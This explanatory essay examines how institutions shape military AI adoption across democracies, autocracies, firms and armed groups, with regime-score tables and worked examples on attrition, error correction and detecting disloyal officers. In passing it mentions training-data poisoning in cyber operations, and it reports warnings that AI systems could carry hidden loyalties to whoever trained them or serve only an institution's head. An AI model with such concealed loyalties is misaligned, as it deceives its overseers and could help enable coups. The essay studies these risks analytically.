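# How democracies, authoritarian states, AI firms and armed groups differ in using AI for strategic competition

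## Who the actors are and what is being compared

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use, or that others use on their behalf, for work ranging from supplying spare parts to choosing what to attack. Democracies and authoritarian states both invest in it, private companies drive most of the innovation, and armed groups have started to acquire it. The question is whether these actors' very different institutions change how they make strategy for competing with rivals, carry it out, and convince others that their threats and promises are real.

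A targeting program might combine drone video with intercepted radio traffic and rank possible targets for an officer to approve. An elected government that uses it may have to explain a bad strike to a legislature, a court or a newspaper. A one-party state can use the same program without facing those audiences, though its officers may be slow to report that a system their superiors have praised does not work. The company that maintains the software approves no strikes, but it writes the updates and may decline to renew the contract. An armed group that receives a copy from a foreign sponsor has few lawyers and few servers, and the sponsor may keep control of the algorithm. If the results differ even though the code is identical, the reason may be the actors' institutions, but it may also be their money, the danger they face, the terrain they fight on or their access to computing power.

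### Military AI and its users

In *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, Black, Eken and colleagues (2024) examined the effects of military AI at the level of national strategy. Much of the debate about military AI is narrower and concerns "killer robots". They wrote the study at RAND Europe, the European arm of the American research institute RAND, for the British defence and foreign ministries.

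Many of the applications they describe are undramatic. In intelligence, software merges secret and public data and shows analysts the most relevant items. In logistics, it forecasts demand so that planners can set stockpiles. A decision-support system analyses information and suggests options to a human, who makes the decision; one version tests a proposed plan by running it many times against a simulated opponent. In cyber operations, AI automates network defence, while an attacker may try to "poison" the data that the other side's model learns from. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Black and colleagues illustrate the case for high autonomy with an uncrewed combat aircraft in a dogfight, where reaction speed matters and the enemy has probably jammed the link to a human overseer.

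Institutions may not matter equally across this range of uses. Forecasting demand for tank engines raises few political questions in any country, while a weapon that picks its own targets raises many, at least in countries where people are free to ask them.

A democracy is a state with contested elections and with courts and a press that can check its leaders. An authoritarian state lacks some or all of these. An AI firm builds advanced models, or the military systems and infrastructure that run on them. AI firms are non-state actors, as are armed groups, criminal networks and proxies (groups that fight on behalf of a foreign government). These categories are connected, since a firm's freedom to refuse to work for the state depends partly on the regime it operates under. Chinese law, as Black and colleagues note, compels private firms to support the state's goals, whereas Google met a high-profile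 backlash over its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme.

### Regime type is a scale

Researchers usually measure regime type by asking experts many narrow questions about each country and combining the answers. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and has two parts. The electoral part covers free and fair elections, the right to vote, and freedom of expression and association. The liberal part covers civil liberties, the rule of law, and the checks that courts and legislatures place on the executive. V-Dem also sorts countries into four categories. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral autocracy holds them, but without enough freedom or fairness to count as democratic. An electoral democracy meets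 that standard, and a liberal democracy also has effective checks on the executive and equality before the law.

The latest scores, for the end of 2025, come from *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), which ranks 179 countries and territories.

| Country | Liberal Democracy Index | Rank | Electoral part | Liberal part | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 0.59 | 48 | 0.69 | 0.85 | Electoral democracy |
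| United States | 0.57 | 51 | 0.74 | 0.75 | Electoral democracy |
| India | 0.26 | 105 | 0.38 | 0.58 | Electoral autocracy |
| Ukraine | 0.24 | 108 | 0.39 | 0.52 | Electoral autocracy |
| Turkey | 0.11 | 140 | 0.29 | 0.23 | Electoral autocracy |
| Russia | 0.06 | 162 | 0.17 | 0.15 | Electoral autocracy |
| China | 0.04 | 171 | 0.07 | 0.14 | Closed autocracy |

This table fits poorly with the idea of a contest between a democratic camp and an authoritarian one. Ukraine is in the same category as Russia, which invaded it. V-Dem no longer classifies the United States or Israel as a liberal democracy, although it flags both as close enough to the line that they might belong above it. The difference between their two scores is smaller than the measurement error, since each score has a standard deviation of more than 0.05.

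India and Ukraine are closer to Russia than to the United States on the electoral part of the index, but closer to the United States on the liberal part, which covers courts and legislatures. The liberal part is the right measure for arguing that military AI fares differently where judges and legislators can interfere. On that measure, the two countries look much less like autocracies than their label suggests.

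Scores also change over time, and the American score fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in a single year. Nord and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to weaker checks by Congress and pressure on the media, while the electoral components held steady. Their indicator for oversight of the executive dropped from 3.2 in 2023 to 1.4 in 2025, on a scale from 0 to 4. Such oversight is the part of democracy that matters most for military AI, because legislative committees sometimes investigate procurement contracts, which seldom decide elections.

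Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators, Michael Coppedge, John Gerring, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Jan Teorell, warn in a commentary printed with the report that the cut-off points between categories are arbitrary. Countries in the same category may be quite dissimilar, and countries in different categories may be nearly alike. The scores are safer to use than the categories, but they describe a political system as a whole, and even a vigorous parliament may never see a classified programme.

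### RAND Europe's framework

Black and colleagues distinguish an actor's potential for advantage from its propensity for advantage. Potential is raw capacity, meaning the size of the economy and population, resources and geography. Propensity is how much of that capacity the actor can turn into useful results, which depends on how well the state apparatus works and how dynamic industry, universities and society are. Performance in a contest depends on both, and also on luck and what opponents do.

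Read literally, performance is something like potential multiplied by a conversion rate, the share of potential that a state turns into results. The paper gives no figures for either term, but invented ones show why the distinction matters. A state with a potential of 100 that converts 30 per cent of it performs at 30, and so does a state with a potential of 60 that converts 50 per cent. An observer who sees only the results would miss that the second state makes far better use of what it has. Most arguments about regime type are about the conversion rate, so they need a comparison that holds potential constant.

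Propensity appears across what the study calls the strategy cycle. An actor first makes a strategy by choosing goals and means, and can use AI at this stage to gather intelligence or test plans in wargames. It then orchestrates the strategy by bringing ministries, allies and companies into line. Because military software needs constant updating, Black and colleagues expect this stage to require a deeper relationship than the ordinary one between customer and supplier. Next, the actor implements the strategy through diplomatic, informational, military and economic instruments. Throughout, it sends signals and reads those of others, and the results inform the next round of strategy.

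The study reports more concern about unintended effects in signalling than in any other area. Each side already knows its own aims imperfectly and its rival's even less well. If machines help to produce and interpret signals, misreadings can occur at more points. Wargames by RAND and others have pointed to rapid escalation when players feared, rightly or wrongly, that AI would give the adversary a decisive advantage, such as the ability to strike first. Institutions may also matter, for instance if an elected leader faces a higher "audience cost", the political damage from backing down in public.

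Black and colleagues claim that democracies have both advantages and disadvantages. Open societies tend to be better at attracting AI talent and supporting start-ups, and they can share technology with allies. But they are also more exposed to AI-driven manipulation of information, and concern for privacy and civil liberties limits the data they can use for training and the weapons they will accept. Some of their engineers do not want to work on lethal systems.

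According to the study, AI gives authoritarian governments better tools for surveillance and repression, which they can also export. These governments can compel companies to help. The main example is China's policy of military-civil fusion, which draws civilian firms and universities into military modernisation, although Chinese commentators themselves complain of slow progress. Autonomous systems may appeal especially to rulers who doubt the quality or loyalty of their troops. Yet the same rulers may be reluctant to use AI in their own decisions, because dictatorships discourage people from reporting unwelcome facts and often split their security forces to keep rivals weak.

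These last two claims are in tension, because distrust of subordinates can lead a ruler to replace soldiers with machines but also to reject a machine that contradicts the leadership. Both rest on what political scientists call the loyalty–competence trade-off, a ruler's choice between able subordinates who might rebel and loyal ones who perform worse. Which effect is stronger may depend on the application, so autocrats might be keen on autonomous drones but wary of candid decision-support systems. The study does not establish which effect is stronger and cites no research for either claim.

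The study begins its discussion of non-state actors with firms, which it regards as both indispensable partners for defence ministries and a source of dependence. A government can become locked in to one vendor, or a foreign supplier of computing can limit its freedom of action. Extremist groups could use AI for propaganda, for planning and, in more extreme cases, in the attacks themselves. States such as Iran may supply proxies with AI-enabled weapons, and a sponsor that controls the algorithms gains a stronger hold over the group and can more easily deny responsibility. Criminal networks could obtain surveillance and hacking tools that only capable states once had. Most of this is conjecture about the future. The study's actual cases, such as Houthi attacks with Iranian drones, show that proxies use uncrewed systems but not how much AI those systems contain.

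The study's method explains why so much of it is phrased with "may" and "could". The ministries commissioned it as a scoping exercise in March 2024, and the team carried it out in four weeks. The researchers listed 1,500 publications, reviewed about 200, and interviewed 54 officials and experts for up to an hour each. Some interviewees worked for companies with an interest in the subject, including Palantir, BAE Systems and Google DeepMind. Most worked for British organisations, and the list includes no Chinese or Russian institution, so the study describes authoritarian decision-making from the outside. The team declined to attach probabilities to the risks it identified, and Black and colleagues count "deep uncertainty around AI impacts" among their most important findings.

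A framework built this way helps researchers decide where to look. Its claims about actor types are hypotheses, some of which have fairly clear tests. If distrust of soldiers drives autocrats towards autonomous weapons, autocrats who fear a coup should buy more of them than equally rich and equally threatened autocrats who do not. If openness helps democracies use AI, their advantage should remain after accounting for wealth and the talent it attracts.

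### Few cases and many differences

The greatest obstacle to such tests is the small number of countries. Black and colleagues recognise only two superpowers, the United States and China, and no other state matches their combination of talent, data and computing infrastructure. With only two countries, every difference between them fits the outcome equally well. A regression on *n* countries can estimate a baseline and at most *n* − 1 separate effects, so two countries allow only one effect, and the data cannot show which one to choose.

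The United States and China differ in many ways besides their politics. Taiwan lies close to the Chinese mainland, while American forces would have to fight far from home, and this alone gives the Pentagon a reason to want autonomous systems that offset China's greater numbers. American firms have had better access to advanced chips, partly because Washington restricts what China can buy. A Chinese shortfall in military AI might therefore reflect one-party rule, American export controls, or both. Wealth, threats, geography and computing power are all potential confounders, meaning that they vary with regime type and may be the real cause of a difference that looks political.

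Adding more countries helps less than one would hope. Of the top fifteen countries in the Global AI Index, a ranking of civilian and general AI capacity that Black and colleagues reproduce, twelve are democracies under V-Dem's 2025 categories. The three autocracies are so different that an average would describe none of them. China is a one-party superpower, Singapore is a city-state, and India is the most populous country in the world.

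The same ranking gives some reason to suspect that threat and size explain part of what is usually attributed to regime type. Singapore, Israel, Switzerland and Finland all rank far higher than their populations would predict. Black and colleagues point to their shared conscription, sharp popular awareness of danger, and defence problem confined to the homeland. Their political systems differ widely, with V-Dem scores ranging from 0.36 for Singapore to 0.84 for Switzerland. Black and colleagues also attribute Ukraine's rapid adoption of military AI since February 2022 to the existential threat from Russia, and describe Israel's systems as the product of repeated rounds of fighting. This evidence is suggestive at best, because four small states chosen for their success cannot show what happens to threatened small states in general.

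The cases are also not independent. American and Chinese officials each cite the other's progress as a reason to spend more, allies share technology, and proxies depend on their sponsors. War may also change a country's regime score, because governments under attack often restrict the press and postpone elections. Comparing one country with itself over time removes fixed differences such as geography. The sharp fall in the American score seems to allow such a comparison, but AI changed enormously over the same months, so a simple before-and-after comparison would confuse the effects of the two changes.

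Secrecy also biases the comparison. Military programmes are largely classified, and governments and firms exaggerate what they do reveal. Countries whose legislatures and newspapers investigate failures leave a fuller record of them, which can make democracies appear less competent than autocracies whose failures stay hidden.

No single kind of evidence solves all these problems. Theory can explain why a ruler who fears a coup might distrust an AI system that gives candid answers, but not how often that fear decides a purchase. Cross-country statistics can adjust for wealth and threat where someone has measured them, but they work better for arms, wars and alliances in general than for advanced AI, where there are few cases. Randomised experiments deal with confounders most cleanly, but they measure how survey respondents or officers react to a scenario. Simulations with language models show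 how the models behave, not how a cabinet does. Doctrine and declarations record what an actor wants others to believe. Purchasing records are harder to fake, but they end at delivery and so don't show whether the system worked. Wars provide evidence of actual use, but it comes from a few belligerents with strong reasons to distort their accounts. Case studies of firms and armed groups can trace a decision step by step and sometimes show that a supposed mechanism operated, but they can't show how common it is.

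## Theories of how institutions shape military use of AI

Most theories about institutions and military AI were first developed to explain older phenomena, such as the spread of aircraft carriers or the weakness of armies whose rulers fear them. Researchers have extended these theories to AI by argument, because few armed forces have used advanced AI long enough to test them. Researchers broadly agree that acquiring the technology is easier than reorganising around it, but disagree about which governments reorganise well.

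### Money and reorganisation

Adoption-capacity theory, which the American political scientist Michael Horowitz set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), explains who gains from a military innovation by how much money and organisational change it requires. The money pays for equipment, which costs less if civilian industry already makes something similar. Armed forces must also overhaul recruitment, training, doctrine and careers before the innovation works. In Horowitz's account, an organisation handles this overhaul better if it spends money on experiments, defines its purpose broadly, and is young enough that few insiders have a position to protect.

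The Royal Navy pioneered the aircraft carrier but used its aircraft mainly as scouts for battleships. The American and Japanese navies treated the carrier as a floating airfield, rebuilt their fleets around it, and got most of the benefit. Horowitz also gives a low-cost example, suicide bombing, which older armed groups with established methods still adopted less readily than younger ones did.

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine, as an enabling technology with many uses. The money and reorganization it requires therefore vary by application. Training a leading model is very expensive, but running one that somebody else has released can cost very little. An army can adopt software that plans routes for supply lorries with little reorganization, but software that gives a lieutenant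 the analysis a general's staff used to provide disrupts the whole hierarchy. Where civilian firms lead development, rivals should catch up quickly and the first adopter should gain little. Applications that need secret data, special hardware and a new chain of command should give the first adopter a longer advantage.

In this theory, regime type can matter only indirectly, by changing how much money a government has or how willing its armed forces are to reorganise. Two equally rich states with equally flexible armed forces should do equally well, whoever rules them. By the same logic, a small, young armed group should be quick to adopt cheap commercial tools but should struggle with anything that requires a data centre.

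The theory becomes circular if researchers infer an army's flexibility from its success with AI. To avoid this, they have to measure flexibility beforehand, for example by the share of the budget spent on experiments. Secret budgets make that difficult, especially in authoritarian states.

A RAND calculation shows how much may depend on reorganisation. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) examines quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* illustrates the first of these with 300 autonomous jets fighting 950 simpler drones, where each jet is nine times as lethal as a drone. Under Lanchester's square law, a First World War-era model of attrition,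 a force's strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. The jets score 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones 950² = 902,500, so the drones win.

The drones may also be cheaper than the jets. The RAND team estimates that one Chinese J-20, a piloted fighter, costs as much as 4.7 robotic fighters similar to the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American drone. If each of the 300 jets costs as much as a J-20, the 950 drones cost about as much as 202 jets. However, the drones' win depends on the square law's assumption that every aircraft can reach every opponent. If range or jamming breaks the battle into separate duels, each side's strength is proportional to its numbers rather than to their square, and the jets win by 2,700 to 950.

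An air force that wants the cheaper fleet must accept heavy losses of machines and resist adding features to each one. Officers who built their careers on crewed aircraft may object, as may legislators with a factory in their district, and an autocrat's favoured arms manufacturer may object just as strongly. The RAND team expects the side that manages the transition best to gain the advantage, and that may not be the side with the best algorithm.

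### Data and judgement

Horowitz's theory does not specify what an organisation must be good at. Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, proposed an answer in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). Machine learning makes prediction cheap. Prediction here has the statistical sense of filling in missing information, such as tomorrow's weather or the identity of a vehicle in a photograph. When a good becomes cheap, the goods used with it become more valuable. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay gives the example of cheap bread raising demand for butter and jam. The goods used with prediction are data and judgement. Judgement means deciding which outcomes are worth having. For example, when the forecast gives a 40 per cent chance of rain, whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much a person minds getting wet.

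Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by whether the data are good and the goals are clear. When both conditions hold, a force can automate the task, as it might when forecasting demand for spare parts. When the data are good but the goals are unclear, people and machines should work together. Clear goals with bad data invite "premature automation", in which a machine pursues a simple objective based on a false picture of the situation. People should keep the tasks that have neither good data nor clear goals. Lindsay thinks most command decisions are poorly suited to AI because they depend on common sense and wide background knowledge.

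Neither regime type has an obvious lead in data. An authoritarian state can collect information about its citizens with few legal limits, which should help with facial recognition and domestic policing, though it helps much less with recognising a camouflaged missile launcher. Countries at peace have little combat data. Their main substitute is realistic exercises, which are useful only if commanders are willing to record their failures. Democracies may restrict the use of personal data, but they can pool radar, sonar and imagery with allies.

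It is even harder to say which type of regime has the advantage in judgement. Automation needs goals that are clear to the people who write the software and set its thresholds. A dictator can announce a single goal and silence objections, but some rulers keep instructions vague so that they can blame subordinates later. Elected governments argue about war aims in public and may settle them late or not at all, but once they do, officers and lawyers usually know the limits. Lindsay expects factions to disagree about aims and legitimate targets in any war, so any regime's advantage would be a matter of degree.

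Lindsay also revives a warning from the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan to shoot down ballistic missiles. Parnas argued that nobody could make the system's software reliable, because nobody could test it under realistic conditions before the one war in which it had to work. Other military software becomes dependable only because people repair it in the field, and the US Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter to do so. Modern AI similarly requires institutions that let soldiers tell engineers when a system is failing, and let engineers change it without waiting weeks for permission from the capital.

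Part of Lindsay's argument is dated because it treats AI as automating mainly prediction, whereas current AI agents also plan and carry out long tasks. This weakens the claim that people must supply everything around a prediction, but somebody still has to decide what a strike is for and how many civilian deaths would be too many. Lindsay also warns that the open, rule-bound order that helps companies develop AI gives hostile states more institutions to infiltrate. This warning, which concerns democracies most, has held up better.

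### Command under a ruler who fears a coup

Whether soldiers dare to report a fault depends partly on how much their ruler fears a coup. Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) describes how coup-proofing, the measures that protect a ruler from the army, weakens that army in war. A ruler who fears a coup promotes loyal officers over able ones, limits large and realistic exercises, keeps decisions at the top, and discourages officers from sharing information with one another. These measures make it harder for officers to conspire, but also for tanks, artillery and aircraft to fight together.

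Each of these practices would make military AI less effective. Units that seldom train together produce little data on how they would fight together. A network that gives every commander the same picture of the battlefield would also help plotters coordinate, so the ruler has a reason to split it up. Officers who owe their posts to loyalty may lack the skill or incentive to question a bad AI recommendation. Such a regime would probably buy impressive individual systems but connect them poorly.

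In Talmadge's cases, the balance between internal and external threats explains battlefield performance better than the label "authoritarian" does. North Vietnam, a one-party state whose leaders had little fear of a coup, fought very effectively. South Vietnam's leaders feared their own generals, and most of their army fought badly despite generous American equipment. Iraq's performance against Iran improved late in their war, after defeats persuaded Saddam Hussein to relax some of his controls on the army. This complicates comparisons between democracies and autocracies, because a dangerous neighbour may push a dictator towards the practices that make AI useful.

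The main dispute about command is whether a sufficiently capable AI system at headquarters could direct everything, making delegation unnecessary. Under mission command, senior leaders set an objective and local units decide how to reach it. Burdette and colleagues expect this approach to survive, according to ScienceBlog, because the constraint is information rather than computing ability. Forward units and headquarters each know things the other does not. Combining data from many sensors is also so hard computationally that no amount of processing power guarantees an answer in time, and an enemy with cheap decoys can make the problem harder.

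If that is right, rulers who insist on central control make their forces less effective in battle. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, built a strategy on this idea (CNAS 2021). It argued that the United States should learn to fight with damaged networks while damaging those of China and Russia, whose highly centralised command would cope less well. The strategy assumes that American units would act on their own when the network fails, but elected leaders can micromanage too, and live drone feeds make it tempting.

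China is the most important test of these theories. In *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future...*, Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026) found disagreement in Chinese military writings over mission command, which lets lower levels decide more for themselves. Some researchers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, argue that battlefield data will overwhelm commanders without such delegation, but Beijing's strong preference for political control works against delegation. The RAND team expects the PLA to adopt mission command unevenly and incompletely.

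They consider three outcomes. If Beijing comes to trust its officers and delegates fully, the PLA would make faster and more resilient decisions, American attacks on its command networks would achieve less, and Chinese leaders might become more willing to use force. If party control remains the priority, decisions would stay slow and inflexible. In the intermediate case, senior leaders embrace delegation but mid-level commanders do not trust their subordinates. Generals then bypass those commanders, and some units perform well while others exceed their authority. For a rival, this may be the most dangerous outcome in a crisis because Beijing would have less control over its front-line forces.

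This evidence consists mostly of arguments among strategists, who may have little influence. In Defense News' *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* (2025), Beauchamp-Mustafaga said some PLA units were experimenting with mission command in exercises, but that it was unclear how widely. The experiments seem to involve special forces and warships in distant waters. These units operate far from headquarters, so distance could explain their autonomy just as well as a change in political trust could.

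### Bad news and biased data

Central command depends on accurate information. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI will often leave dictators knowing less. Censorship and fear distort the information that reaches a ruler, and a model trained on that information reproduces the distortions while making them look scientific. The ruler acts on the model's output, officials adjust their reports to match, and the model is then trained on those reports.

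For a military version, suppose that 60 of a division's 100 tanks work, but its officers, afraid of punishment, report 90. A model trained on such reports forecasts little need for spare parts, so headquarters sends fewer. The number of working tanks falls to 50, and the officers, who now have more to hide, still report 90. Because these reports seem to confirm the forecast, headquarters may not discover the problem until the division has to fight.

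*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes the same incentives in Chinese domestic policing. Local officials suppress alerts when their superiors demand stability and inflate them when told to be vigilant. Vendors overstate their products' reliability. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest over a banking scandal. A central analyst using those codes to track infections would have wrongly inferred an outbreak.

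Automation can also bring leaders bad news that subordinates would have withheld to protect their careers, such as a fault detected by a sensor in a tank's engine. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) describes a Chinese anti-corruption system called Zero Trust, which compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. An official can falsify one record fairly easily, but it is much harder to make that record agree with bank, land and travel data. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026) argues that AI gives rulers scale, speed and efficiency, but also gives citizens tools to expose their rulers' corruption.

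In 2019, local governments in China began to scale back Zero Trust under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. Gunitsky suspects the system worked too well. The officials may also have sincerely objected to false accusations, and the number of people flagged is not enough to determine how many were guilty. In either case, officials could obstruct a system that threatened them.

Both effects can be real, because they apply to different kinds of data. An officer who controls a maintenance log can falsify it, but cannot easily alter a satellite photograph of an enemy airfield. AI should therefore help dictators more in locating enemy equipment than in judging their own army's readiness or the enemy's will to resist, where flattery and ideology have more influence. Democratic armed forces also exaggerate their readiness, and Lindsay observes that military organisations tend to measure their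 own performance when real goals are unclear. In a democracy, however, an auditor or reporter may challenge the numbers. Farrell, Newman and Wallace see a different danger for democracies, where they expect AI to deepen political polarisation.

### Machines in place of subordinates

A ruler who cannot trust subordinates' reports may prefer to replace the subordinates. Seva Gunitsky, a political scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026 that AI offers two ways out of the loyalty–competence trade-off, because it can monitor subordinates more closely or do their jobs. Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian state broadcaster RT, has remarked with satisfaction that some of its presenters do not exist and so cannot be arrested. AI presenters also cannot protest on air, as Marina Ovsyannikova did in 2022 when she walked onto a live broadcast with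 an anti-war sign.

A disloyal subordinate is more dangerous in an army, because he has weapons. An autonomous weapon will not refuse to fire on a crowd or join a mutiny unless somebody has altered its software, so a ruler who fears a coup should want such weapons most for the palace guard and internal security. Their obedience also worries people in democracies. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that an AI workforce could be loyal only to the head of an institution. An elected leader who wanted to stay in power illegally would then need the consent of far fewer soldiers and civil servants.

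Gunitsky and Schneier think the plan defeats itself, because engineers must build, maintain and retrain the AI systems. The ruler cannot judge this work and so depends on a smaller, less transparent group than before. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who came to install and remove emperors. An engineer could delay an alert by a few hours or degrade a camera feed while a rival marched on the capital. Gunitsky compares this to the revolt of June 2023, when Yevgeny Prigozhin's mercenaries advanced on Moscow and Vladimir Putin had to rely on the security services for information.

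Russia's behaviour offers some support. When technology workers began to leave the country after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Kremlin offered them subsidised mortgages and deferments from conscription, and exempted their firms from taxes. It also let the workers avoid the mobilisation seven months later. Gunitsky reasons that a regime cannot know which few engineers it will need, so it has to keep the whole pool. But any government at war might protect a scarce and productive workforce, so the policy does not prove that Putin fears engineers.

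Most autocracies cannot build leading AI models themselves, so they will rely on foreign suppliers for the AI they use to protect their rulers. The United Arab Emirates plans to hand half of its federal government's operations to AI agents within two years, but two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate its main data centre. The American government can interrupt such services. In June 2026 an American export-control order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut them off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Rulers have long used foreign guards to prevent coups, because foreigners have no local following. Byzantine emperors employed Varangians, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid half a billion dollars for a foreign battalion to put down internal revolts. Software is harder for a ruler to watch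 than a battalion, because a foreign supplier can change it from another continent.

A ruler could reduce this dependence by hiring rival teams and giving each only part of the system. Like other forms of coup-proofing, this would probably reduce effectiveness, because teams that cannot see each other's code will struggle to make the parts work together. More capable AI might eventually do the maintenance itself, as one researcher assured Gunitsky it soon would. The ruler would then depend on whoever trained the AI, and Davidson and colleagues warn that such a system could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect.

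Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that even a regime with perfect monitoring needs people to carry out repression, and that those people can shirk, defect or disobey. Anastasopoulos and Lian report, for example, that cameras did not stop millions of people in Iran from protesting in January 2026, and that the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, with a death toll that may have passed 30,000. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that officials who delay, leak or refuse have long protected democracy, but that AI surveillance will let autocrats root them out. The two views conflict mainly over whether a ruler can identify such people before they act.

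### Finding twenty disloyal officers

Anastasopoulos and Lian call the central difficulty in predicting disloyalty "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". Any system that predicts disloyalty needs a threshold above which it flags a person, and lowering that threshold catches more real opponents but also more innocent people. Better software flags fewer innocent people for each opponent it catches, but the autocrat still has to choose how many wrongly flagged people to accept in order to catch more opponents.

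Their article concerns citizens, but the same arithmetic applies to an officer corps. Suppose 20 of 10,000 officers are disloyal. A sensitive detector catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of loyal officers. A stricter one catches 70 per cent and wrongly flags 1 per cent.

| Detector | Plotters flagged | Plotters missed | Loyal officers flagged | Plotters as a share of all flagged |
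|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 19 | 1 | 499 | 3.7% |
| Strict | 14 | 6 | about 100 | 12% |

Even with the strict detector, seven out of eight suspects are innocent, because loyal officers outnumber plotters by 499 to 1. The sensitive setting catches five more plotters than the strict one but implicates about 399 more loyal officers, or 80 for each extra plotter. A ruler should accept this only if missing one plotter is more than 80 times as bad as wronging one loyal officer. A ruler who thinks a single successful plotter means death may well accept it, even though the sensitive setting implicates a twentieth of the officer corps.

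False accusations can also turn loyal officers against the ruler. If 5 per cent of the 499 wrongly accused officers turn, that adds 25 plotters, more than the 19 the detector caught. The purge makes the ruler less safe if more than 3.8 per cent of the wrongly accused turn with the sensitive detector, or more than about 14 per cent with the strict one. These calculations assume that the ruler punishes everyone the detector flags and that the wrongly accused can still do harm.

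Investigation could help by adding a second test. If that test had the same error rates as the sensitive detector and made its mistakes independently, about 18 plotters and 25 loyal officers would fail both. Real tests are unlikely to be that independent, since a jealous colleague's denunciation may influence both the software and the human investigator. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that human review also sacrifices the speed the regime wanted from automation.

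Officers are in some ways easier to monitor than ordinary citizens, because the army already has their files and controls their official communications, and AI works better when the state knows whom it is watching. But successful coups are rare and differ from one another, so a coup detector has few examples to learn from, and intelligence officers know how to avoid leaving traces. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect people under surveillance to change their behaviour until earlier warning signs stop working.

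The dilemma hardly restrains a regime that does not mind punishing innocent people. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), describes how China combines biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores to control the Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and concludes that this kind of surveillance works as intended. False alarms about army officers do more damage to a ruler, who depends on the officers in a way that the Chinese state does not depend on a persecuted minority. Democracies face the same base rates when they look for spies in their own ranks, but they can offer a better way to correct mistakes, such as an appeal to somebody outside the chain of command.

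### Speed and correction in democracies

Democratic constraints affect what governments buy as well as how fast they buy it. Voters may punish leaders when soldiers die, which gives elected governments a reason to replace soldiers with machines. The immediate advantage is fewer casualties and perhaps more patience for a long war, but leaders may start wars more readily if few of their own citizens risk dying in them.

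Democracies that want to avoid casualties and autocracies that fear coups might buy the same autonomous weapons, so purchase totals alone could not distinguish their motives. Where they deploy the weapons would be more informative. A government trying to avoid casualties would probably send them where its soldiers would otherwise die, while a ruler who fears a coup would probably keep some near the capital under personal control. A shortage of recruits could also lead any regime to deploy them in the first way.

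Law and oversight slow a government down. Officers in a democracy may have to explain a strike to an investigator or a court martial, and Lindsay points out that machine learning suits tasks where nobody needs a detailed explanation. Procurement rules add more delays. Authoritarian governments can skip many of these steps and compel firms to help, which is the basis for the claim that they will adopt military AI faster.

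Autocrats can decide to adopt AI faster than democratic leaders, and autocracies probably do have an advantage in speed where a single order is enough, as with cameras or missiles. That advantage does not extend to every stage of adoption. Russia's digital development minister told a forum that AI could replace half of the country's officials, a promise that would meet resistance in any democracy, but adoption takes more than announcing or delivering a system. The later stages require officials to share data, change routines and admit failures, and people within autocracies can block those steps too, as the retreat from Zero Trust shows. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, find that many PLA decision-makers are coming to see integration as a major challenge that could also create vulnerabilities.

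The value of this advantage depends on how quickly each side corrects mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an autocracy starts using a targeting aid in year one and a democracy does so in year three. Each system initially gives bad advice in 40 of every 100 cases. The autocracy removes 10 per cent of its remaining errors each year, because officers hide them, while the democracy removes 40 per cent. In year three the autocracy is ahead, with 32 errors per 100 cases to the democracy's 40. The democracy takes the lead in year four, with 24 errors to 29, and by year six it has 9 to the autocracy's 24.

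The timing of war therefore matters a great deal, because in year two the democracy has nothing to use. If secrecy or weak oversight means the democracy also removes only 10 per cent of its errors a year, it stays two years behind for good. An elected government gets the benefit of correction only if somebody can inspect the programme.

Parnas's resignation shows that a government may allow public criticism and still ignore it. He published his objections, which would have been dangerous in many states. Yet people told him they knew the software was impossible but wanted the project to continue because it might fund good research, and the Strategic Defense Initiative went on for years. Lindsay sees the same danger in military AI today, since contractors and their allies in government gain a great deal from each programme while the costs are spread thinly across everyone else.

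War can also make any regime correct its mistakes faster, because defeat is hard to conceal. Both Russia and Ukraine have adapted during their war. Peacetime is therefore the better test of whether institutions matter, but it offers fewer chances to observe failure.

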